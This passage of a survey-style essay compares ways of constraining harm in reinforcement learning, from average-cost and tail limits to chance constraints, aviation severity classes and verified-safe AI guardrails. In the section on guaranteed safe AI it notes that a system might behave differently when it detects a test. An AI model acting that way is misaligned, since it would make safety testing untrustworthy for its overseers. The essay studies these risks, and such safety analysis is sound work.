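OQ-SAC kept the tail cost within budget in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The table's figures are averages over training runs, so they can hide runs that exceeded the budget. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian's average tail cost of 18 is within budget, but at least one of its three trained policies exceeded the budget.

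The tail constraint was not essential to OQ-SAC's success. A version that penalised average cost instead was just as safe on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. SAC-Lagrangian also reached a safe tail on HalfCheetah and Hopper when they lowered its cost budget in training from 25 to 10 or 5, though with only one training run per setting.

Tetteh and Fleming think the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot sets its own speed, so it can stay under the limit almost every time and still earn a high reward. OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget 100% of the time on HalfCheetah but only 7% of the time on PointButton1. When they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, the cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four and 177 with eight, with nearly the same reward. The exception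 was two hazards, where the robot earned no reward and 94% of its episodes were within budget, yet the cost of the worst tenth was 116.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires kept nearly all runs of a navigation task within the same budget, while also including the remaining budget in the state, so these results don't show that the tail of the cost distribution is uncontrollable in navigation tasks. The training details probably matter as much as the type of task.

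### Similar averages in a survival game

A plot of average reward against average violations can completely hide differences between methods. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) explains that both averages are weighted sums of the state-action frequencies, so a method that controls each episode separately cannot stand out on such a plot.

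Agents learned to play Craftax, a survival game, with penalties for acts such as killing harmless animals. One agent earned full reward only while an episode had at most one violation. A second was trained with a Lagrangian limit of 0.5 violations per episode on average, and a third lost a fixed amount of reward per violation. Their average rewards were 34.2, 34.3 and 35.3. Over about 2,400 test episodes each, they committed more than one violation in 0.4%, 1.3% and 13.8% of episodes.

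The gap between the first two agents is small here but was much larger in a second scenario, where a violation meant cutting too much wood. The per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent with the closest reward did so in 55%. But Singh and colleagues matched the two agents by reward, so the Lagrangian agent may have been within its own average limit. One of the three training runs in this scenario also collapsed.

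### Language models under an average harm limit

When a safety constraint limits only the average harm score, a language model's safe answers can offset its harmful ones. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a model on human feedback with one score for helpfulness and another for harm, where harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below. They wanted every answer to have a harm score of at most zero, but limited the average instead, which they call a "surrogate objective", because guaranteeing the safety of every possible answer is hard with reinforcement learning. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that two answers scoring −10 and 5 pass on average, although the second is harmful. A small Llama model that they trained with Safe RLHF had an average harm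 score of −6.92, well below the limit of 0, but 23% of its answers exceeded the limit. Penalising only the positive part of each score cut that share to 9%. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model, and report less harmful answers than Safe RLHF gives. Their constraint adds up the improvements at each quantile and ignores any quantile that gets worse, so in principle a model could pass even if its worst answers were more harmful than the reference model's. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the trade-off between helpfulness and harm during generation.

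### Training, small tables and confidence

Readers can also mistake safety after convergence for safety during training. Kushwaha and colleagues note that most theoretical results concern the final policy, and that keeping intermediate policies within limits is much harder. The Wachi survey lists 18 expected-cost algorithms that learn by interacting with their environment, of which 12 have no safety guarantee, five have a guarantee only after convergence, and one has a guarantee during training as well. Müller and colleagues warn that earlier Lagrangian methods can be fully unsafe in half of the training episodes while their average policy meets the limit. Their own bound on the sum of positive violations is stronger, because if that sum is S, at most S/x episodes can use a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit by x or more.

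A guarantee proved for a small table of states doesn't cover a neural network. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) proves that, with high probability, a learned policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most a chosen error x. The proof requires at least 1,280·S·H²/x² samples, where S is the number of states and H is the length of an episode. For 1,000 states, 100 steps and an error of 1, that is 12.8 billion samples, and logarithmic factors raise the number further. The theorem doesn't apply to a walking robot, because the robot's states can't be listed.

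Vignola and colleagues prove their result for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The proof can require a very large number of sampled models, but they report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their experiments support the method, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover runs with fewer samples than the proof requires. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, which used neural networks instead of tables, eight of nine results missed even the average limit.

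The phrase "with high probability" causes a different confusion, because it usually refers to the outer of the two layers of probability, the randomness in the sampled data. The 2025 method of Chittepu and colleagues gives confidence that a language model's average harm score is below a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes it as replacing the limit on the average with a "high-confidence probabilistic safety guarantee". A reader could easily take that to mean harmful answers are improbable.

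### Where an average is the right limit

Researchers have good reasons for using averages. An average is easier to estimate because every test episode contributes to it, while Tetteh and Fleming's tail figure for each policy rests on ten episodes out of 100. It is also much easier to optimise, which is why Dai and colleagues settled for it. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure limits, which are stricter, usually lower the reward.

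For some costs, the average is what the operator cares about. Singh and colleagues give the examples of power and bandwidth budgets, where savings in one episode offset overuse in another. Wear on a robot's wheels is similar. Suppose each delivery causes 1 unit of wear on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 independent deliveries, the total wear has a mean of 10,000 units and a standard deviation of 100. With a limit on the average, the operator can therefore predict when to replace the wheels to within a few per cent, and it doesn't matter which deliveries caused the wear.

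## Whether catastrophic and minor harms belong in one cost signal

A limit on average cost suits wheel wear, but an episode cost usually adds small harms like wear to much larger ones. In the delivery robot's cost function, hitting one person adds 5,000 points, the same as scraping 50 cars or driving too close to people for 83 minutes.

When harms share a budget, reducing one can leave room for more of another. Suppose a robot incurs one point of cost for each second it spends too close to people and 5,000 points for hitting someone, and its average cost per run must not exceed 10. If it spends nine seconds per run too close to people, the remaining point allows it to hit a person in 1/5,000 = 0.02% of runs. If better sensors cut the nine seconds to four, six points remain, and the robot may hit people in 0.12% of runs, six times as often. A learning algorithm will use that allowance if riskier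 driving earns more reward.

A cost of 1 for every unsafe step does not reflect how severe the violation is. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning, charges a fixed cost for speeding, leaving the permitted area and touching the ground with a restricted limb. Only its height limits and some of its hazard zones have costs that grow with the violation. Under a fixed cost, driving slightly over the speed limit costs the same as driving at twice the limit. If that cost is 1 per step, following someone too closely for ten steps costs ten times as much as a one-step collision.

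### The reward hypothesis

The main theoretical argument for a single signal is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising this total could produce intelligence. They note that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as aversion to risk.

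Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis is true. A person's preferences between uncertain outcomes must satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two outcomes, if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
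- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

Continuity creates an exchange rate between harms. A scrape is worse than a clean run and better than hitting someone, so some probability of hitting someone must be exactly as bad as a guaranteed scrape. With the robot's costs of 100 for a scrape and 5,000 for a hit, that probability is 2%. An operator who finds that shocking can raise the cost of a hit to 100 million, which lowers the probability to one in a million. The axiom requires only that some such probability exists, and people who drive across town to save a little money seem to accept some probability of a serious crash in exchange.

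A fixed exchange rate also prevents waste. Suppose the robot's rules accept up to 10 extra scrapes to prevent one hit in one district, and up to 1,000 in another. The operator could tighten the rules slightly in the first district and relax them in the second, which would prevent about 990 scrapes without changing the number of hits.

A single cost signal also simplifies learning, because the algorithm needs only one cost critic and one multiplier. If near misses tend to precede collisions, including them in the signal also gives the learner frequent feedback about the risk of collisions, which are rare.

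But the axioms don't support a budget on the summed cost. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can violate both independence and continuity. For example, a rule that at most 1% of runs may hit someone can violate independence. Suppose a risky plan earns a lot and hits someone in 2% of runs, while staying in the depot earns nothing and hits nobody. The operator has to prefer the depot. Now suppose that, whichever plan the operator picks, there is a 50% chance it is replaced by a third plan that hits nobody. Picking the risky plan now leads to someone being hit in 1% of runs, which meets the limit, so the operator prefers it.

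Someone who accepts the axioms should therefore subtract the weighted harms from the reward and drop the budget. Keeping the budget means rejecting the axioms, so adding the harms together then needs another justification.

### Prices that are hard to defend

Many people deny that any exchange rate exists between scraped paint and injured pedestrians. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that have no common measure.

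In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues with more practical objections. The engineers who set the weights are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the system in use. With separate signals, other people can see which harm the system accepted to avoid another and change the trade-off after an incident, sometimes without retraining.

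Vamplew and colleagues also note that a weighted sum can never select some balanced options. Suppose the operator can choose between three routes for a month of deliveries:

| Route | Scraped cars | Bruised pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Back streets | 100 | 0 |
| High street | 0 | 10 |
| Ring road | 60 | 5 |

If one bruise counts as k scrapes, the ring road beats the back streets only when k is below 8 and beats the high street only when k is above 12. No value of k selects the ring road, although it is the only route that meets limits of 80 scrapes and 6 bruises. This objection is weaker if the operator can mix routes. Choosing between the back streets and the high street at random each day averages 50 scrapes and 5 bruises, which is fewer scrapes than on the ring road and the same number of bruises.

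*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that some multi-objective and risk-averse tasks can't be expressed with any single reward that depends only on the present step. Bowling and colleagues agree about such rewards, but they handle risk aversion by letting the reward depend on more of the history. Sauté RL similarly adds the remaining safety budget to the state.

#### Estimating a sum with one huge term

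Assigning a higher cost to a catastrophe tightens the bound that Markov's inequality gives on its probability, but it also makes the average cost harder to measure. For the delivery robot's policy C, which hits a person in 0.1% of runs, an estimate from 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 5 points, as large as the average. If the robot also starts spending one more second per run too close to people, 1,000 episodes are too few to show the change. Detecting it reliably, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about 2.5 million episodes. Separate signals keep the frequent harms measurable, though they don't make the collisions easier to estimate.

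If the harm has a heavy tail, its average may be infinite. Suppose the probability that damage exceeds x is 1/√x, for x of at least 1. The average damage is then infinite, so it exceeds any finite budget. The CVaR is infinite too, because it is never below the average. A chance constraint still works, since the probability that damage exceeds 10,000 is 1%.

Real damage has some upper limit M, which makes the average 2√M − 1. That is about 2,000 if M is a million and about 200,000 if M is ten billion, so the designer's guess about the worst conceivable accident determines the result. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

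### A separate limit for each class of harm

The simplest alternative is a separate limit for each class of harm. The robot might be allowed an average of nine seconds per run too close to people, a scrape in 1% of runs and a hit in one run in a million. Better sensors would then no longer make room for extra collisions. A limit also holds when incentives change. If the reward for fast delivery doubles, a robot with a fixed penalty per hit will accept more hits, but a robot under a limit won't.

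Separate limits still imply exchange rates between harms, though. At the best policy, each limit has a multiplier, the reward the robot would gain if the designer relaxed that limit slightly. If allowing one more scrape would add 2 points of reward and allowing one more hit would add 200, the limits equate one hit with 100 scrapes, and that rate can change with the street and the weather. Defenders of a single signal can fairly say that the designer is still setting this rate, but without looking at it. Reading the multipliers after training would at least reveal it.

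Some learning methods can handle several limits at once. *Beyond Hard Constraints* extends its method to track a separate remaining budget for each harm, and allows only actions that are safe under all of them.

Another approach, Constraints as Terminations, converts violations into a probability of losing all later reward. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) explains that the method divides each violation by a running estimate of the largest violations of the same constraint, so that units don't distort the result. It then multiplies each quotient by a cap, which is 1 for hard constraints and lower for soft ones, and uses the largest product as the probability. Two soft violations worth 0.2 and 0.1 therefore give a probability of 0.2, not 0.3.

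Dividing by the largest violation removes the difference in severity between a strained motor and a collision, so the caps must be set to restore it. The penalty is also weak near the end of an episode, when little reward remains to lose.

#### Aviation's limits per flight hour

Aircraft certification has used severity classes for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits the average probability per flight hour of each failure condition, such as the loss of a particular function, according to its severity class.

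| Class | Typical effect on people | Limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Aircraft manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures. Above that level, the limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity. Each limit applies separately, so an aircraft with very few hazardous failures isn't allowed more catastrophic ones, as it would be if the factor of 100 were an exchange rate.

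The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left one in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The limit doesn't cap the number of conditions, so an aircraft with 1,000 of them, all at the limit, would have ten times the original total rate.

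The FAA doesn't rely on probabilities alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. The regulation also has special rules for hidden failures, which can leave an aircraft one fault away from disaster for many flights while the average probability of catastrophe per hour still looks acceptable. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

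### Limiting the peak cost

A designer can also limit the largest cost of any single step instead of the sum:

max(c₀, c₁, …, c_{T−1}) ≤ d.

With a limit of 100, a hit is never allowed, and no number of scrapes adds up to one. But repeating a scrape then adds no further penalty, so a robot that scrapes every car in the street also complies.

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of limit. To make it learnable, they estimate the peak from each state s, in the undiscounted case, as

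V(s) = max( c(s), E[V(s′)] ),

where s′ is the next state. The formula averages over next states before it takes the maximum. If crossing a road carries a 0.1% chance of a hit costing 5,000, the estimated peak is 5, which passes a limit of 10. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that their version matches the true peak limit only when the system has no randomness.

They also show that the usual Lagrangian argument can fail for peak costs. In their example, one action gives a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the episode. The other gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the agent choose again. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.4. A true peak limit would forbid the second action and leave a reward of 4. The averaged version lets the agent take it with probability 0.8 at each step, for an expected reward of 25.7. The best value of the penalised problem is 64.8 rather than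 25.7, so a multiplier method may not find the constrained optimum.

The gap seems to come from drawing a new action at every step. An agent that instead decides once per episode and continues forever with probability 0.8 earns 0.8 · 80 + 0.2 · 4 = 64.8 with the same average peak of 0.4.

Their algorithm works to reduce the peak cost when it is over the limit and otherwise to raise reward, without using a multiplier. In tests on a simulated cart that balances a pole under randomly altered gravity, its peak cost was zero, while a Lagrangian method broke the limit.

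### Strict priority and thresholds

A lexicographic order ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without the continuity axiom, preferences need a list of numbers compared in this way. Under the paper's "Safety First" axiom, a gamble with any nonzero probability of the catastrophic outcome is worse than every safe one. In this framework, the best policies keep many convenient properties of ordinary decision problems that constrained problems lose.

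One objection is that even a tiny reduction in catastrophe risk then overrides everything else. Every delivery carries some risk of hitting someone, so the robot would never leave the depot. Even between two delivery routes, the estimated risks will almost never be exactly equal, so reward will almost never affect the choice.

Experiments by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* show both this problem and an opposite one. On a grid with unsafe squares, where random moves could push the agent off course, their safest algorithm earned no reward at all. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every algorithm collided about as often as a random driver, but the lexicographic ones still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but a real car that can't learn to avoid collisions shouldn't be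 on the road.

The usual reply is to ignore small differences. Skalse and colleagues keep every action whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of the best and choose among those by reward. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the system can be. But the tolerance applies at every step, and their bound on the total loss of safety is τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01% per step can become 1% overall.

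A fixed threshold avoids that build-up. Once the probability of a hit is below, say, one in a million, the robot treats all lower values as equal and turns to its next objective. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that earlier algorithms of this kind were heuristics without guarantees, and that some never reached the goal. They propose updating the policy directly, which they think could fix these problems.

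When the robot can meet the threshold, this is the same as an ordinary constraint, and the robot gets no reward for being safer than required. The two differ when it can't. If ice makes it impossible to meet the limits on both hits and scrapes, the constrained problem has no solution, but a robot with ordered thresholds keeps the risk of a hit as close to its limit as possible and lets the scrapes increase.

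## Which constraint suits catastrophic failures

A designer who gives catastrophes their own limit, as aviation does with its severity classes, still has to choose the form of that limit. A failure counts as catastrophic here if it is irreversible and rare, and the harm often has no known upper bound. Suppose the delivery robot's battery can catch fire inside an apartment block. Later safe deliveries don't undo the fire, it may happen once in billions of runs, and nobody knows beforehand whether it would kill one person or three hundred.

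| Constraint | Irreversible event | Very rare event | Harm with no known upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | Safe runs can offset it, unless it is the only thing that costs anything | Training batches almost never contain it | The average may be infinite, or depend on a guess |
| Per-step chance | The risk adds up over the steps | Can state any probability, but testing takes very many steps | The size of the harm plays no part |
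| Joint chance | Limits the probability that it happens at any time in the episode | Can state any probability, but testing takes very many episodes | The size of the harm plays no part |
| CVaR | Safe runs in the worst fraction α can offset it | Comes to the average divided by α if all other runs cost nothing | Infinite whenever the average is infinite |
| Almost-sure | Forbids it | Fails at any probability above zero | The size of the harm plays no part |
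| Robust | Forbids it under every disturbance in W | Covers rare disturbances inside W and none outside | The size of the harm plays no part |

Chance constraints suit catastrophic failures better than they suit ordinary costs. They ignore how far a run exceeds the budget, which is usually a defect, but here it means the designer doesn't have to assign a number to the harm from the worst possible fire. The designer still has to choose the threshold at which a failure counts as catastrophic. Above that threshold, a fire that kills one person counts the same as one that kills three hundred, unless the designer sets a stricter probability limit for larger fires.

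### A single irreversible event

As with the exploding chemical plant, an expected-cost limit of ε is equivalent to a joint chance constraint at ε if the fire ends the run and has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the designer doesn't discount. If p is the probability of a fire during an episode, the CVaR of this cost is p/α when p is at most α, so a CVaR limit of d means that p may be at most αd. All three constraints limit p, so choosing among them is a matter of notation.

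### Ten million deliveries a year

Suppose the operator's fleet makes 10 million deliveries a year for ten years, and the operator accepts at most a 1% chance of any fire in that time. That is 100 million episodes. By Boole's inequality, the target holds if the probability per episode is at most

0.01 / 100,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in 10 billion. Spread over 600 steps, that is one in 6 trillion per step.

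The number is far below the 1% allowances common in research papers, which would permit up to 100,000 fires a year in this fleet. It is close to the aviation requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one per 6 billion ten-minute deliveries.

An expected-cost limit on the undiscounted fire indicator can express the target, as can a joint chance constraint or a CVaR limit with a suitable α and d. An almost-sure constraint is stricter than the operator wants, and possibly stricter than any battery can satisfy. A robust constraint cannot express the target because it does not specify how often disturbances fall outside W.

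An operator can't directly test whether a policy meets the target failure rate of one in 10 billion. At 95% confidence, that would take 30 billion episodes without a failure, or 3,000 years of the fleet's work. Even ten years without a fire would only show a rate below about one in 33 million, which is 300 times the target. A robust constraint is the easiest to prove, for example by finding an invariant set, but it doesn't include the target failure rate, and the proof covers only W and the assumed dynamics.

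### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose an engineer nevertheless derives one in 10 billion from a model of the battery. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is conditional on the argument being sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

If the model is wrong with probability one in 1,000, and the battery catches fire in one run out of 10,000 when it is wrong, the second term is one in 10 million. That is a thousand times the stated risk, so the engineer's calculation hardly affects the total.

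The true flaw rate may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examined the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that the collider would create matter able to destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of failing.

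The safety case for the collider did contain a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived cosmic rays, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this after the machine had run for five years, and still found a very low risk. A model error had worse consequences in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, where the designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the reactions of lithium-7.

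One objection is that an error in a risk estimate could as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is tiny, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no risk could ever be acceptable. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them fail. The 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider did this for black holes with three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it are wrong.

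The least certain quantity is P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea of its value. A battery can be perfectly safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed. Still, anyone who quotes an extremely small probability should estimate P(X | not A). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the black-hole study, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When the quoted probability is that small, the only part of the formula that matters is the part that covers a flawed argument.

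#### One mistake shared by every episode

The thousandfold increase applies to the next delivery. Over ten years the result is much milder, because a wrong model is wrong for all 100 million deliveries together. If it is right, the chance of at least one fire is 1%. If it is wrong, a fire is practically certain, probably on the first day. The total is

0.999 · 1% + 0.001 · 100% ≈ 1.1%,

which only just misses the operator's target. The same numbers give an average of ten fires over the decade, since there is a one-in-1,000 chance of about 10,000 fires. No operator would let the fleet run that long. For an irreversible event, a joint chance constraint over the whole deployment therefore describes the operator's risk better than a limit on each episode or on the average number of fires.

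Testing also becomes useful again when it only has to catch a flawed model. The probability of passing n test episodes and then failing the next one is at most 1/(2.7n). With 3.7 million test episodes, a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong model therefore adds at most one in 10 billion to the risk of passing every test and then failing on the next delivery. This takes about four months of the fleet's work instead of 3,000 years. The calculation assumes that the test conditions match the real ones and that the one-in-1,000 figure is right.

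### Coherent risk measures for robots

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, look for a measure of risk between the average and the worst case. They observe that a passenger would take little comfort from hearing that a car doesn't crash on average, while a car designed never to crash would never leave the garage. They define risk as the deposit that an imagined agency would require from a robot's owner to cover the costs the robot may cause.

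Adding two axioms to the four that define coherent risk measures leaves only weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. The first is that when two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks. The second is that two policies with the same distribution of costs carry the same risk.

Their case against value at risk, and so against chance constraints, is an example with three outcomes:

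| Probability | Policy 1 cost | Policy 2 cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

At the 30% level, the value at risk is 2 for the first policy and 1.99 for the second, so minimising it selects the second, which can cost 10 billion. Minimising CVaR selects the first. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026), a paper on robot planning, still takes this position and uses the same class of measures, which it calls spectral risk measures.

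Majumdar and Pavone's argument is convincing for costs that vary in size, such as repair bills. It mostly doesn't apply to a single catastrophe, and they say that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. Their starting axiom also requires costs to be measured in money, and no deposit makes up for a death. If the harm has no known upper bound, the agency can't calculate the worst-case deposit. *RCSP* (2026), a navigation method that averages the worst simulated futures, assumes a finite upper bound on risk to justify estimating that average from samples.

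Rare failures are a further problem for CVaR limits. With a budget of 10 and α = 1%, a CVaR limit keeps fires to one in 10 billion only if the designer assigns a fire a cost of a billion points, 200,000 times the robot's cost for hitting a person. The designer has to work backwards from the probability to get that cost, so it would be simpler to specify the probability as the limit.

### Proofs against a world model

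*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems. Testers can miss failures, conditions change after release, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

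Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The specification may be absolute or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Human behaviour is hard to predict both accurately and transparently, so they suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours and the verifier check the specification against each one. This check is a robust constraint within a larger probabilistic argument.

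A guarantee proved in a model is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most x at each of n steps, a specification proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − x)ⁿ. To guarantee a failure probability of at most one in 10 billion over 600 steps, x has to be about one in 6 trillion. The formula is pessimistic, since most model errors don't start a fire, but it shows how little a proof alone can establish about such rare events.

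Critics say that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens accordingly.
- An AI that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible.
- Every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

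The last reply seems right. The second covers only deliberate harm, because a battery can catch fire without anyone understanding the world. Even for planning systems, an accurate model might exist only in a form that people can't inspect.

Planning against a model is also subject to a version of the optimizer's curse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose model loses track of a hidden obstacle, so the planner finds a clear path where the obstacle is and takes it. A verifier that uses the same model would approve the path. If the model is wrong, an optimised policy may therefore be much more likely to cause harm than an arbitrary one.

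A theoretical limit is less of a problem for this programme. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier will fail to certify some sufficiently complex systems that meet their specification. This makes the verifier less useful but not less safe, since a sound verifier never certifies a system that violates its specification. A developer could also choose to verify only part of a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests turning some of what a model has learned into verified code, much as a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise her mother.

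Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the main public funder of this approach, runs a £59 million programme on it. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity because AI had advanced faster than it expected. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, published a new version of its thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She still wants specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. As AI takes over the proofs, she expects trust to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. She also wants monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model, which helps against model error if a catastrophe gives some warning.

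### Bounds that allow for several theories

A designer can also put the doubt about the model into the probability bound. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the committee always acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it never underestimates the true one. Their method applies the idea to theories with unequal support:

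1. Give every theory a starting weight, and update the weights as data arrive.
2. Rank the theories by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a set share of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
3. For a proposed action, take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.
4. Block the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

If the share is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk stays at or below the estimate at every step. A single δ therefore covers the whole deployment. The fleet's operator could allow 0.5% for δ and 0.5% for fires, which limits the fire risk to one in 20 billion per delivery. But any remaining theory that predicts a risk of one in a billion would then stop the delivery. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution among their open problems.

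In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if the reward went above a threshold. With a very small share, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large share, it seldom intervened, and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed explosions in many episodes when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because that risk can add up to 93% over 25 steps. Limiting the risk to 1% for the whole episode would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

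The bound also requires the true theory to have some starting weight. A hazard that appears in no theory gets no probability, however cautious the committee is.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by the same group, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI that only predicts, with a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far. They prove, under assumptions about the training process, that it is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous when used with the guardrail. This result is more limited than the group's earlier work in one respect, because it measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data and excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data. The second term in Ord and colleagues' formula covers those mistakes, so the theorem doesn't provide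 the probability that the fleet's operator needs.

### A robust core and a probability for the rest

These positions can be combined. For rare catastrophes, the most workable design seems to be a joint chance constraint over the whole deployment, met mostly through a robust constraint. The robust constraint handles every disturbance in W, and the chance constraint's allowed failure probability covers what W and the proof leave out.

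Control researchers have reached similar designs using robust and probabilistic constraints. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a robust constraint, with disturbances from a known bounded set. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that such bounds are rarely known in practice and make controllers too conservative, so it uses probabilities instead.

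*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) presents a robot arm controller that can give either a hard or a probabilistic safety guarantee. If the designer knows the disturbance bound, the guarantee is absolute. Otherwise, the method estimates the bound by conformal prediction, which ranks recent errors and picks a value that the next error will exceed with probability at most ε. Safety then holds with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the recent errors are representative of future ones.

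Estimating a bound this way for a failure probability of one in 10 billion would take about 10 billion samples, so for catastrophes the bound has to come mostly from physics. A long-run guarantee is weaker still. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation with Multi-Step Coverage* (2026) updates its bound as data arrive, and the bound holds on average in at least a fraction 1 − ε of time intervals. That suits errors a system can recover from, but a single interval in which the bound fails may be enough to cause a fire.

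For the fleet, the operator can split the 1% with Boole's inequality:

P(any fire in ten years) ≤ P(the argument is flawed) + P(some disturbance falls outside W).

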